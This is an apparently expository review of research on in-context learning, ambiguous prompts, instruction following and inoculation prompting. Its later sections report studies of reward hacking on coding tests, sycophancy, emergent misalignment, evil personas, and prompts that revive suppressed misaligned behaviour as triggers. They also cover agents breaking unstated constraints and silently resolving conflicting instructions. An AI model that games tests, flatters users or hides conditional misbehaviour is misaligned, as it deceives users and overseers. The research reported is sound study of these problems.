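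The benefit of vote-k depended on how the program chose prompt examples from the 100 labelled ones. When it chose them at random, using vote-k to decide which examples to label was no better than random selection on two of three tasks, and on dialogue it was much worse (35.6% against 43.8%). Vote-k also didn't help when Su and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the labelled examples. They suggest that unusual examples do less harm in a prompt because the program retrieves only the closest matches to each question, whereas fine-tuning uses every example. In support of this, vote-k did improve fine-tuning once they removed the outliers.

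The gains were larger when the test data came from a different source. On CivilComments, vote-k added 5.5 points when the test comments resembled the pool and 9.9 points when they concerned different identity groups. This fits the Waterbirds result, in which careful selection also helped most when the test data did not follow a pattern in the training data.

In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing the 16 examples in each prompt. They tested 15 GPT and OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on 24 tasks. Choosing the examples most similar to the test question worked best, followed by choosing a varied set. Choosing the examples the model was most uncertain about generally worked worst, behind random choice.

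But unlike Su and colleagues, they measured perplexity, which is high when the wording of a text is hard for the model to predict. A text's label can be obvious or doubtful however unusual its wording is. "The lawyer visited the doctors" would have low perplexity, yet it is a counterexample to the overlap shortcut when the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer". The study shows that strangely worded examples make poor prompts, but leaves open whether examples with doubtful labels do. The pattern also began to reverse with model size, as smaller GPT models did better with the lowest-perplexity examples and the 20-billion-parameter one did better with the highest-perplexity examples.

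Choosing examples by similarity requires extra labelling, which the comparison leaves out. Each test question needs its own 16 examples, so the method assumes that labels are available for any example in the pool. The labels also have to be correct, since accuracy on most datasets fell sharply when Margatina and colleagues replaced them with random ones.

Neither study tested whether its prompts encouraged shortcuts, and choosing similar examples could either discourage or encourage them. For a test pair with complete word overlap, the closest labelled examples might also overlap heavily. If some of them are not entailments, they show that overlap doesn't guarantee entailment, and such counterexamples helped GPT-3.5 in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. But most high-overlap pairs in MNLI are entailments, so all 16 examples in the prompt could support the shortcut of treating overlap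 as entailment.

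## What a task description settles and what it leaves open

An instruction such as "Sort these by shape" can resolve an ambiguity for every case at once, whereas well-chosen labels resolve it one case at a time. The instruction helps only if the model uses it, and early language models often did not.

### Six tasks that need an instruction

Tamkin and colleagues tested this with AmbiBench, the benchmark they introduced in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. It has six tasks in three pairs. Templates generate sentences with two features, either of which could determine whether the label is X or Y.

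| Pair of features | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Human or animal; indoors or outdoors | The duck is in the canyon |
| Religious or secular leader; "he" or "she" | He is in the museum with the rabbi |
| Proper or common noun; negated or not | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio |

In the first experiment, each prompt contained two labelled sentences, such as "The hawk is in the canyon" (X) and "The director is in the museum" (Y). The model had to label "The hiker is in the meadow", which has a human subject like the second sentence and an outdoor location like the first. An informative instruction named the feature that mattered, while an uninformative one replaced its name with "category withheld". The researchers also gave the prompts to 84 people, each of whom saw only one.

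With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected, except that people always picked negation as the relevant feature. With the informative instruction, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, although only five or six people saw each task. Among the models, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, OpenAI's largest models trained with human feedback, came close. The 175-billion-parameter base model davinci and the smaller models trained with human feedback did poorly, so neither size nor feedback was enough alone.

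### How quickly examples can settle the question

A second experiment withheld the category and provided up to 20 labelled sentences instead. The two features varied independently, and each value appeared half the time.

An ideal learner starts with four possible rules, because either feature could matter and either of its values could go with X. The first example leaves two rules, one for each feature. These two agree on the next sentence only if both features keep their values or both change, which happens half the time. The chance that n examples still fit both rules is therefore

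(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

While both rules remain possible, they agree on half of all new sentences and the learner has to guess on the other half, so its accuracy is 75%. Its overall accuracy after n examples is therefore 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹.

| Labelled examples | Chance that both rules still fit | Ideal accuracy on the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 99.8% |

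Six examples are enough for a 95% chance of telling the rules apart, compared with 59 for Waterbirds, where the bird and background match 95% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues used a slightly weaker ideal learner than this one for comparison, which they describe as performing at chance until the examples determine the task.

All the models still did considerably worse than that learner. The best model, text-davinci-002, beat the 96 human participants. The participants did about as well as curie, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, which beat the much larger davinci. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling text-davinci-002's performance superhuman, since people may tire or lose concentration over 20 dull sentences.

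Accuracy depends on which examples a prompt contains, as well as how many. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts with equal numbers of examples on two tasks, including matching countries to sports. Examples that pointed to a single rule gave higher accuracy than examples that fitted several, and the gap generally grew as the prompts got longer.

This kind of ambiguity can easily arise by accident. Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named people. Both examples in the prompt happened to use Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. For other names, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes chose a new one. It switched far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of a given origin almost eliminated the problem for other names of that origin.

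### Practice with ambiguous prompts

Models can also learn to handle ambiguity better. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the AmbiBench tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 on all three splits of the tasks, and seemed to do better over the first eight examples.

A control model received the same kind of training, but only one feature varied within each prompt, so the prompts were never ambiguous. It did not improve, which is good evidence that the main model benefited from practice in choosing between rules and not merely from seeing the format. But the test tasks used new features with very similar templates, so the experiment does not show that the skill carries over to ordinary requests.

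Models that performed well could not always state the rule. After 20 examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could sometimes name the withheld category, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but they did poorly on the other tasks. Asking a model to describe the task may therefore be a poor way to check what it is doing.

### Four ways to steer GPT-3

AmbiBench features are about equally easy for a person to describe. Si and colleagues worked with real datasets, where GPT-3 often had a clear preference before anyone told it what to do. They tried four changes to their prompts of 16 ambiguous examples:

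- An instruction described the intended feature.
- Label words replaced the digits, as when "short" and "long" stood for 1 and 0. If no single word was clear enough, a brief question such as "Uppercase words?" came before the label, which made this partly an instruction too.
- An explanation followed each example, such as a statement that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1.
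- Disambiguating examples, labelled by the intended feature, replaced half of the 16.

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of answers that followed the intended feature. The intended feature was either the dataset's own task or the competing feature. The first row gives the share before any change.

| Change to the prompt | Base model, own task | Instruction-tuned model, own task | Base model, competing feature | Instruction-tuned model, competing feature |
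|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions barely helped the base model, as on AmbiBench. For the instruction-tuned model, an instruction worked slightly better on average than replacing eight examples, and it needed no new labels. Explanations were the most effective change, but even with them, the instruction-tuned model followed the competing feature only 64.3% of the time.

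### Why some preferences resist

Averages hide large differences between features. The next table gives the instruction-tuned model's accuracy on the competing feature after each change.

| Own task and competing feature | No change | Instruction | Label words | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment; film or restaurant | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
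| Sentiment; length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Sentiment; final punctuation | 0.9% | about 15% | 3.4% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| Entailment; genre | 34.1% | 75.8% | 96.6% | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| Entailment; word overlap | 39.2% | 35.4% | 36.1% | 42.3% | 51.9% |

Si and colleagues conclude that these methods struggle against a strong prior preference. Bayes' theorem offers a possible explanation, because it multiplies the prior odds of a rule by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose an instruction multiplies the odds of the intended rule by ten. A model that assigned the rule a 30% probability would raise it to 81%, but one that started at 1% would reach only 9%.

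That cannot be the whole explanation. In the punctuation test, eight of the examples contradicted the sentiment rule. A learner who expected one label in ten to be wrong would count each as 9 to 1 evidence for punctuation, or about 43 million to 1 for all eight. That should have outweighed even an extreme preference for sentiment, yet the model followed punctuation only 2.0% of the time.

The kind of feature seems to matter at least as much. The model strongly preferred sentiment to the film-or-restaurant distinction, but any of the four changes reversed this. Its preference for entailment over word overlap was much weaker, yet an instruction to use overlap made no useful difference. Si and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had difficulty recognising features such as overlap. They also suggest that in-context learning may work partly by identifying a familiar task instead of learning a new rule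 from the labels. A prompt full of reviews would then trigger sentiment classification regardless of the labels.

The 49.5% for punctuation with explanations is also less impressive than it looks, since guessing would score about the same.

### Whether models use instructions at all

Two well-known results from 2022 cast doubt on how much models learn from prompts. Webson and Pavlick found that models could do well on NLI even when the instruction was irrelevant or misleading, as Si and colleagues recount. Min and colleagues replaced the labels in prompts with random ones, which often had little effect. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) summarises their conclusion that models relied more on the meaning of the label words, the kind of text and the format.

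Tamkin and colleagues reply that the earlier work on instructions used established tasks with little ambiguity. If a prompt contains pairs of sentences and the labels "yes" and "no", a model may recognise NLI without using the instruction. In AmbiBench, the format and labels are the same whichever feature matters, so a model can identify that feature only from the instruction or the examples. They also point out that the earlier work did not include newer models trained with human feedback.

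I think the reply succeeds on the narrow question, because text-davinci-003 could not have approached human accuracy on AmbiBench without using the instruction. But the older results still describe a real risk. A model that can guess the usual task from the format may keep doing that task when the user wants something else.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests whether small language models follow instructions that conflict with the usual task. It gives them the same input with a standard instruction and with a conflicting one. Small Qwen models often did the usual task in both cases. If the scorer checks only for the usual answers, such a model looks accurate because it ignored the instruction. Larger Qwen models generally followed the unusual instructions better, though not on every dataset.

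### What a description is worth in examples

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measure the value of a description more exactly than earlier work. They treat the description as a prior, a set of beliefs about the task before any examples arrive. The description's effective sample size is the number of additional examples that would reduce the learner's error by the same amount.

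Their mathematical task is to infer d unknown numbers from noisy examples, each of which reveals a random combination of them. A description gives an estimate of every number, with a standard deviation of τ. Its specificity is c = 1/τ², so a narrower estimate has a higher c. If the learner otherwise knows almost nothing, its error is d/c with only the description and d/(t − d − 1) after t examples. The two are equal when

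t = c + d + 1.

With five unknown numbers and c = 100, the description is worth about 106 examples.

A description can be worth far fewer examples if it might be about a different task. Let p be the probability that it is about the right one. When the learner has no examples to check it against and little else is known, the description is worth at most about p²d examples, however specific it is. For five numbers (d = 5) and p = 0.9, that limit is about four, or 4.7 in the less extreme setting that Nguyen and colleagues used for their illustrations. A 10% chance of error therefore reduces the description's value from 106 examples to fewer than five. Once the learner has 100 examples to check it against, the description is worth another 83.5 examples.

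A description can also be correct but incomplete. If it covers only three of the five numbers, it is worth 3.2 examples at first, because nearly all the error comes from the other two. After 100 examples have narrowed those two down, the same description is worth 44.

These figures depend on the set-up, which uses squared error and so penalizes large mistakes heavily. Nobody can determine p or c from an ordinary instruction. But Nguyen and colleagues' advice to add examples to any instruction that may be wrong seems sound even without exact numbers.

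They also tested six language models on a simpler task, estimating a single average from noisy numbers. The prompt stated how precise the description was. An ideal learner gained the equivalent of 34.6 examples from the most precise descriptions. Every model that answered without reasoning gained less than a third of that. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B all had errors close to the ideal learner's.

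In a further test, the prompt warned of a 10% chance that the description was wrong. The ideal value fell to 5.0 examples, and almost all of that value came from checking the description against the data. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal value with reasoning but gained only about one example without it.

The base GPT-3 model barely responded to instructions, while a 9-billion-parameter model can now use a precise description almost perfectly if it reasons first. The two tasks are too different to measure the improvement, and the newer task is purely numerical. For current models, the more pressing questions are what happens when other parts of the prompt contradict the description, and whether the model reveals that something is missing.

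### When instructions and examples disagree

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) test how models respond when examples contradict an instruction. The user asks for a certain behaviour in every answer, such as always replying "USA". The researchers then insert 1 to 50 exchanges in which the assistant does something else, such as replying "EU", and ask a new question.

They tested 13 models with fixed phrases like these and with tasks that need varied responses, such as translating into Russian instead of French. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

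| Model | Fixed phrases | Varied responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10–17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B with reasoning | 68% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |

Reasoning greatly helped GPT-5.2 with fixed phrases, by either of the two figures the paper gives. It didn't always help, since Hermes-4 sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one. Scores on GPQA, the science benchmark, did not predict how well a model resisted the fixed phrases.

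Varied responses may protect a model because it has no single phrase to copy. In a follow-up with three models, labelling each question "science" or "humanities" gave results like those for fixed phrases, even though choosing the label required reading the question. Writing a few sentences of unrelated facts worked at least as well as the tasks.

A model's existing preferences also affected the outcome, as they had with GPT-3. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the fixed-phrase instructions that agreed with its training, such as instructions to say that it loved being helpful or that the earth is round. It followed only 6% of the instructions to say the opposite.

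These conversations are a severe and unusual test. The inserted turns look like the assistant's own earlier answers, and the user never objects to them, so a reader might suppose the user had come to accept the new pattern. Ordinary few-shot examples are different because users supply them to show what they want. Still, the instruction explicitly covered every question in the conversation, and most of the models stopped following it within a few turns.

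A one-sentence instruction can change how a model interprets a word. Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". The instruction raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59% where it fitted the new meaning. A later sentence that used the words in the opposite way reversed the model's preference, although the same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction. The experiment tested one fairly small model answering without reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

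Instructions can also conflict with each other. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas with no rule about which took priority. The models acknowledged the conflict when asked, but they often did the task without mentioning it and frequently favoured one side. A user who saw only the finished work might not know that the model had made a choice.

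### Asking what is meant

A model given an incomplete request can ask a question, state an assumption and continue, or answer as though nothing were missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies research agents' responses into these three categories.

Older chat models nearly always answered ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had several valid readings. The answer to "Who was the president?", for example, depends on the year. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked the questions themselves, even the Claude models requested clarification at most about 5% of the time. The models asked clarifying questions even less often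 when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages.

Su and Cardie describe this as models knowing about ambiguity without showing it. That may overstate what the models knew, because most of them were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions and so tended to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. A model with that tendency would flag many ambiguous questions without understanding what was unclear about them.

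An agent that guesses wrong can waste hours of work or take a forbidden action. *LHAW* (2026) separates requests with several valid readings from those that lack information the agent needs. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of gap on 48 practical tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder. In each task, the goal, the context or the constraints were made either ambiguous or missing. The study ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses, the software that manages an agent's tools and context.

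| What was unclear or missing | Main effect, compared with a complete request |
|---|---|
| The goal | Agents finished the task less often, by 57.2 percentage points |
| The context, such as which data source to use | Agents used about 66,600 more tokens per run |
| The constraints on what the agent may do | Agents obeyed the constraints less often, by 73.0 points, but finished almost as often |

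Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three cases. Obedience fell partly because agents were still scored on rules that had been removed from the request. But a user who forgets to mention a rule is in the same situation, and has little reason to look for a violation once the task is finished.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much clarifying questions could help. Whenever an agent asked one, they replaced its result with that agent's average on the complete request. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the user's reply supplies everything that was missing. Even so, asking would mostly have helped agents complete unfinished work, and most of the broken constraints would have remained. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so developers may be able to change this behaviour without retraining the model.

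*Asking What Matters* (2026) instead proposes training coding agents to ask questions that affect the result and that the user can answer. This training is likely to help more with missing goals than with missing prohibitions, because an agent that does not know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask, while a request with an unstated prohibition can look complete.

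## Changing the training prompt to change what the same labels teach

An instruction that appears only during training can also change what a model learns from its labels. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the labelled responses unchanged, and removes the request after training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The two features always occurred together, as with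 the red squares and blue circles. The labelled answers were identical in both cases, so the sentence added to the prompt largely determined which feature the model picked up. However, the Spanish prompt also weakened the habit of using capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

### The gap between the prompted model and the labels

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They also sketched a theory of it, in which fine-tuning changes a model only as far as its current answers differ from the labels. If the prompt already makes the model's answers match the labels, the model has little left to learn.

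Let T₀ be how often the untrained model shows a trait with an ordinary prompt, T_s how often it does so with the inoculation prompt, and T* how often the labelled responses show it. If training closes the whole gap between T_s and T*, and a fraction k of that change carries over to ordinary prompts, the trait's final rate with an ordinary prompt is

T_final = T₀ + k(T* − T_s).

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The untrained model shows the unwanted trait 10% of the time, 90% of the labels show it, and k is 0.8. Without an added instruction, the training and test prompts match, so k is 1.

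| Added to the training prompt | Trait in untrained model with this prompt | Gap to the labels | Trait after training, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 80 points | 90% |
| Unrelated instruction | 10% | 80 points | 74% |
| Weak request for the trait | 50% | 40 points | 42% |
| Strong request for the trait | 90% | 0 points | 10% |

The same formula applies to the skill the developer wants to teach. Suppose the model solves 40% of problems and the labels are correct for 80%. If the inoculation prompt doesn't affect this skill, the model ends at 72%. But if the prompt raises the skill to 70% before training, the gap between the model and the labels is only 10 points, and the model ends at 48%. A good inoculation prompt therefore has to bring out the unwanted trait without also raising the skill being taught.

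Wichers and colleagues saw both outcomes in a small test with GPT-4.1 mini. When the training responses were playful and brief, asking for brevity in the training prompt removed almost all the brevity from what the model learned but kept almost all the playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, presumably because playful answers tend to be warm. In 32 combinations of trait, training data and prompt, k was usually close to 1.

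### Restaurant reviews with a planted shortcut

In the experiment closest to the shortcuts in earlier sections, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. They filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. In the test data they reversed the correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. They averaged the accuracies for each rating and repeated every condition at least ten times.

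They tried six inoculation prompts, all of which linked ambiance to higher ratings. The best one recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on data with the planted correlation rather than without it. After ordinary training, a corrective instruction at test time made only a small difference, and even the worst inoculation prompt did substantially better.

The wording affected the size of the benefit:

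- Stating the pattern ("Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews") worked better than telling the model to give such reviews higher ratings.
- Referring to ambiance as a listed category worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance".
- Giving the exact ratings for each group worked slightly worse than calling them higher.

Control prompts that made the same statement about food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse. The extra sentence therefore has to describe the right shortcut, not just disappear at test time. In a second version of the experiment, food was the misleading topic and the prompts didn't list topics, which made the pattern less obvious. Inoculation again clearly beat the alternatives.

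No review in the training data contradicted the shortcut, so the model could not have learned from the labels to reject it. But ambiance predicted only whether a rating was high or low, so the model still had to read the review to tell a 3 from a 4. This probably helped it learn about sentiment once the prompt had accounted for what ambiance predicted.

### Code, agreement and insults

Wichers and colleagues ran three other experiments in which the training responses combined a useful skill with a bad habit. They also measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the habit before training, and how this correlated with how well the prompt worked as an inoculation.

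| Task and model | Unwanted habit in the training responses | Result of inoculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Rating by ambiance | Most of the lost accuracy recovered | 0.90 |
| Replies to Reddit posts, Qwen2-7B | Insults | Less harassment with four of five prompts | 0.69 |
| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | Agreeing with the user, who was always right in training | Less agreement with wrong answers, often with slightly lower accuracy | 0.57 |
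| Python problems, Qwen2-7B and Mixtral | Returning the answer to the visible test instead of solving the problem | More correct solutions | 0.57 (Mixtral) |

With two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen2-7B solved more coding problems correctly after training than before, even though every training solution in the main experiment was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad solutions.

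The correlations support a quick way to choose a prompt by trying several on the untrained model and keeping the one that brings out the most unwanted behaviour. But this method may be less precise than the correlations suggest, because the calculations include neutral and unrelated instructions. Part of each correlation could reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. Among relevant prompts, small changes had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but did not reduce agreement with wrong answers.

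Two results also fit the theory poorly. None of the coding prompts made the untrained Qwen2-7B cheat, yet they worked as inoculations. With Mixtral, a prompt containing an example of a cheating solution worked well, though it had not made the untrained model cheat either. According to the formula, these prompts did not narrow the gap to the labels, so they should have given little protection unless k was small. The models may instead have learned during training to connect the cheating with the prompt.

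### Explaining the data or marking the occasion

Inoculation's effect therefore has two possible explanations. The prompt may make the unwanted behaviour unsurprising, which leaves the model less to learn. Or the model may learn the behaviour but associate it with the prompt, so that the behaviour seems to disappear when the prompt is removed.

Tan and colleagues found evidence for the first account in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code had this effect, but including the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training largely prevented it. A prompt about subtle errors in code also worked, while a placebo with nearly the same wording, saying only that users often ask for code, did not. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code because the prompt targeted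 malice in general.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on responses written in an "evil" persona and scored how strongly the model then showed that trait, from 0 to 100. Ordinary training produced a score of 91.7, and training with three alternating inoculation prompts produced 31.6. Neutral instructions and random sentences left at least 95% of the trait in place. Before training, the inoculation prompts lowered the model's average loss on the evil responses from 3.70 to 3.36, which means they made those responses easier to predict, as the first account requires. Neutral prompts raised the loss to 3.83.

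The prompts also moved the training signal for the evil trait close to zero along one direction in the network. When Grant and colleagues removed this part of the signal directly, however, ordinary training still produced the trait and inoculation still prevented it. The drop in loss is therefore the better supported part of the explanation, though it doesn't show what happens inside the network.

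They also found some support for the second account. Most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed from the one used in training. Both processes seem to operate, in proportions that depend on the set-up.

Using one fixed prompt gave much stronger protection than alternating between three. In a similar test on sycophancy, the average score was 5.6 with one fixed prompt, 41.1 with three and 94.1 with none. But stronger protection can also block useful learning. When the evil responses were written in capital letters, using one fixed prompt also kept the model from learning the harmless habit of writing in capitals. Inoculation did little to remove a trait the model already had.

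### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that when a model has partly tied a behaviour to its training prompt, similar prompts can bring the behaviour back. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code seemed safe in ordinary tests, but became misaligned under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not misalign the original model or models trained on secure code.

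In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those answers. Training under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this behavior in nine of ten runs. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also often brought the persona back. After training with a differently worded inoculation prompt, far fewer instructions triggered the persona, so these rates may not apply to other prompts.

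Triggers were weaker when the model was trained on its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. With the inoculation prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time after training on its own answers and 22% after training on the other model's. Prompts with a similar form triggered no misaligned answers when GPT-4.1 had been trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers didn't help every model they tried.

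Similar wording only partly predicts which prompts will trigger a behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly revived a behaviour also put the model into internal states close to those in training. Similarity between internal states was a better predictor than similarity between texts, though the evidence is correlational and comes from two sizes of one model family.

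Researchers have proposed ways to make accidental triggers rarer. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives the clean examples a mixture of neutral, unrelated and negated prompts. This requires knowing which examples are clean. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English sentence with an invented token, which users can't type by chance. The method worked for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, but failed for sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) put such a token into prompts about a special environment, but the word "sandbox" still raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.38.

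### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

A prompt works poorly if the model refuses the request, lacks the ability or doesn't reliably follow instructions. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, avoid this problem by using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a network and later remove. The method has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
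2. Attach it with its weights frozen, and train a second adapter on the real task data, which contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

In one test, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no prompt could bring out an ability the model didn't have. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in ordinary French and did not reliably acquire the cipher, although the task data contained no ordinary French. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it when asked.

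Across nine tests, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly on average than prompts did, but it preserved less of the wanted behaviour. The uncertainty is too large to say how much better the method is overall. Its advantage on accidental triggers is clearer, because the researchers found none that the basic adapter had added in three tests where inoculation prompts had created them. Two versions that adjust the adapter's strength preserved more of the wanted behaviour, but the one that preserved the most brought back some clear triggers.

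The method requires an extra training run and a dataset that shows the unwanted trait in isolation, so someone has to know what that trait is. The dataset doesn't have to resemble the task, since adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as ones trained on matching data.

### Inoculation when models learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training responses, so a prompt that permits cheating can also lead it to cheat more during training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model earned rewards by cheating. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time and became more misaligned in unrelated scenarios, such as one where they could frame a colleague. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, models still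 learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

The prompt had therefore changed how learning to cheat affected behavior in other situations. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the cheating itself depended on the prompt. Two Qwen models exploited a flawed arithmetic task nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

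According to Riché and colleagues, emergent misalignment fell by 75% to 90% when MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used inoculation in production training at Anthropic. But Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit in other models.

### Describing the intended behaviour before the examples

Inoculation describes the behaviour a developer doesn't want. A developer can also train the model on documents about the intended behaviour before training it on any demonstrations. This usually happens in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

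*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such documents can determine which rule a model learns from examples that fit more than one. The models had to choose which ship to send on a trading run, and the two possible rules were to maximise profit or to follow a seven-clause charter. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed one rule or the other. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 8,192 examples, in which both rules led to the same choice.

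| Documents before fine-tuning | Followed the documents' rule after ambiguous examples | After 2% of examples favoured the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% |
| About profit | 92% | 46% |

The percentages come from test cases where the two rules disagreed. When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined which rule the model learned. But 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse the preference. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

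The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations of particular rules. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's clauses, GLM-4.5-Air obeyed the other two 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% after training on unrelated ones. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses in general terms instead of demonstrating them. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another Gemma model, which answered without reasoning, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task.

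Jose and Stastny compared documents with an inoculation prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment across runs, while models trained with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Documents did work when they created a new association. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more such judgements on ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that adding an association is easier than overriding one from pretraining, though they tested only one model and one training environment.

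OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports similarly discouraging results from an experiment that imitated the training of a commercial model. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behaved well, and another on documents in which they behaved badly. The two copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. After reasoning training, they scored about the same on average in realistic agentic tests, and neither differed significantly from a copy trained on neither set of documents.

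## How to find out which shortcuts a model uses

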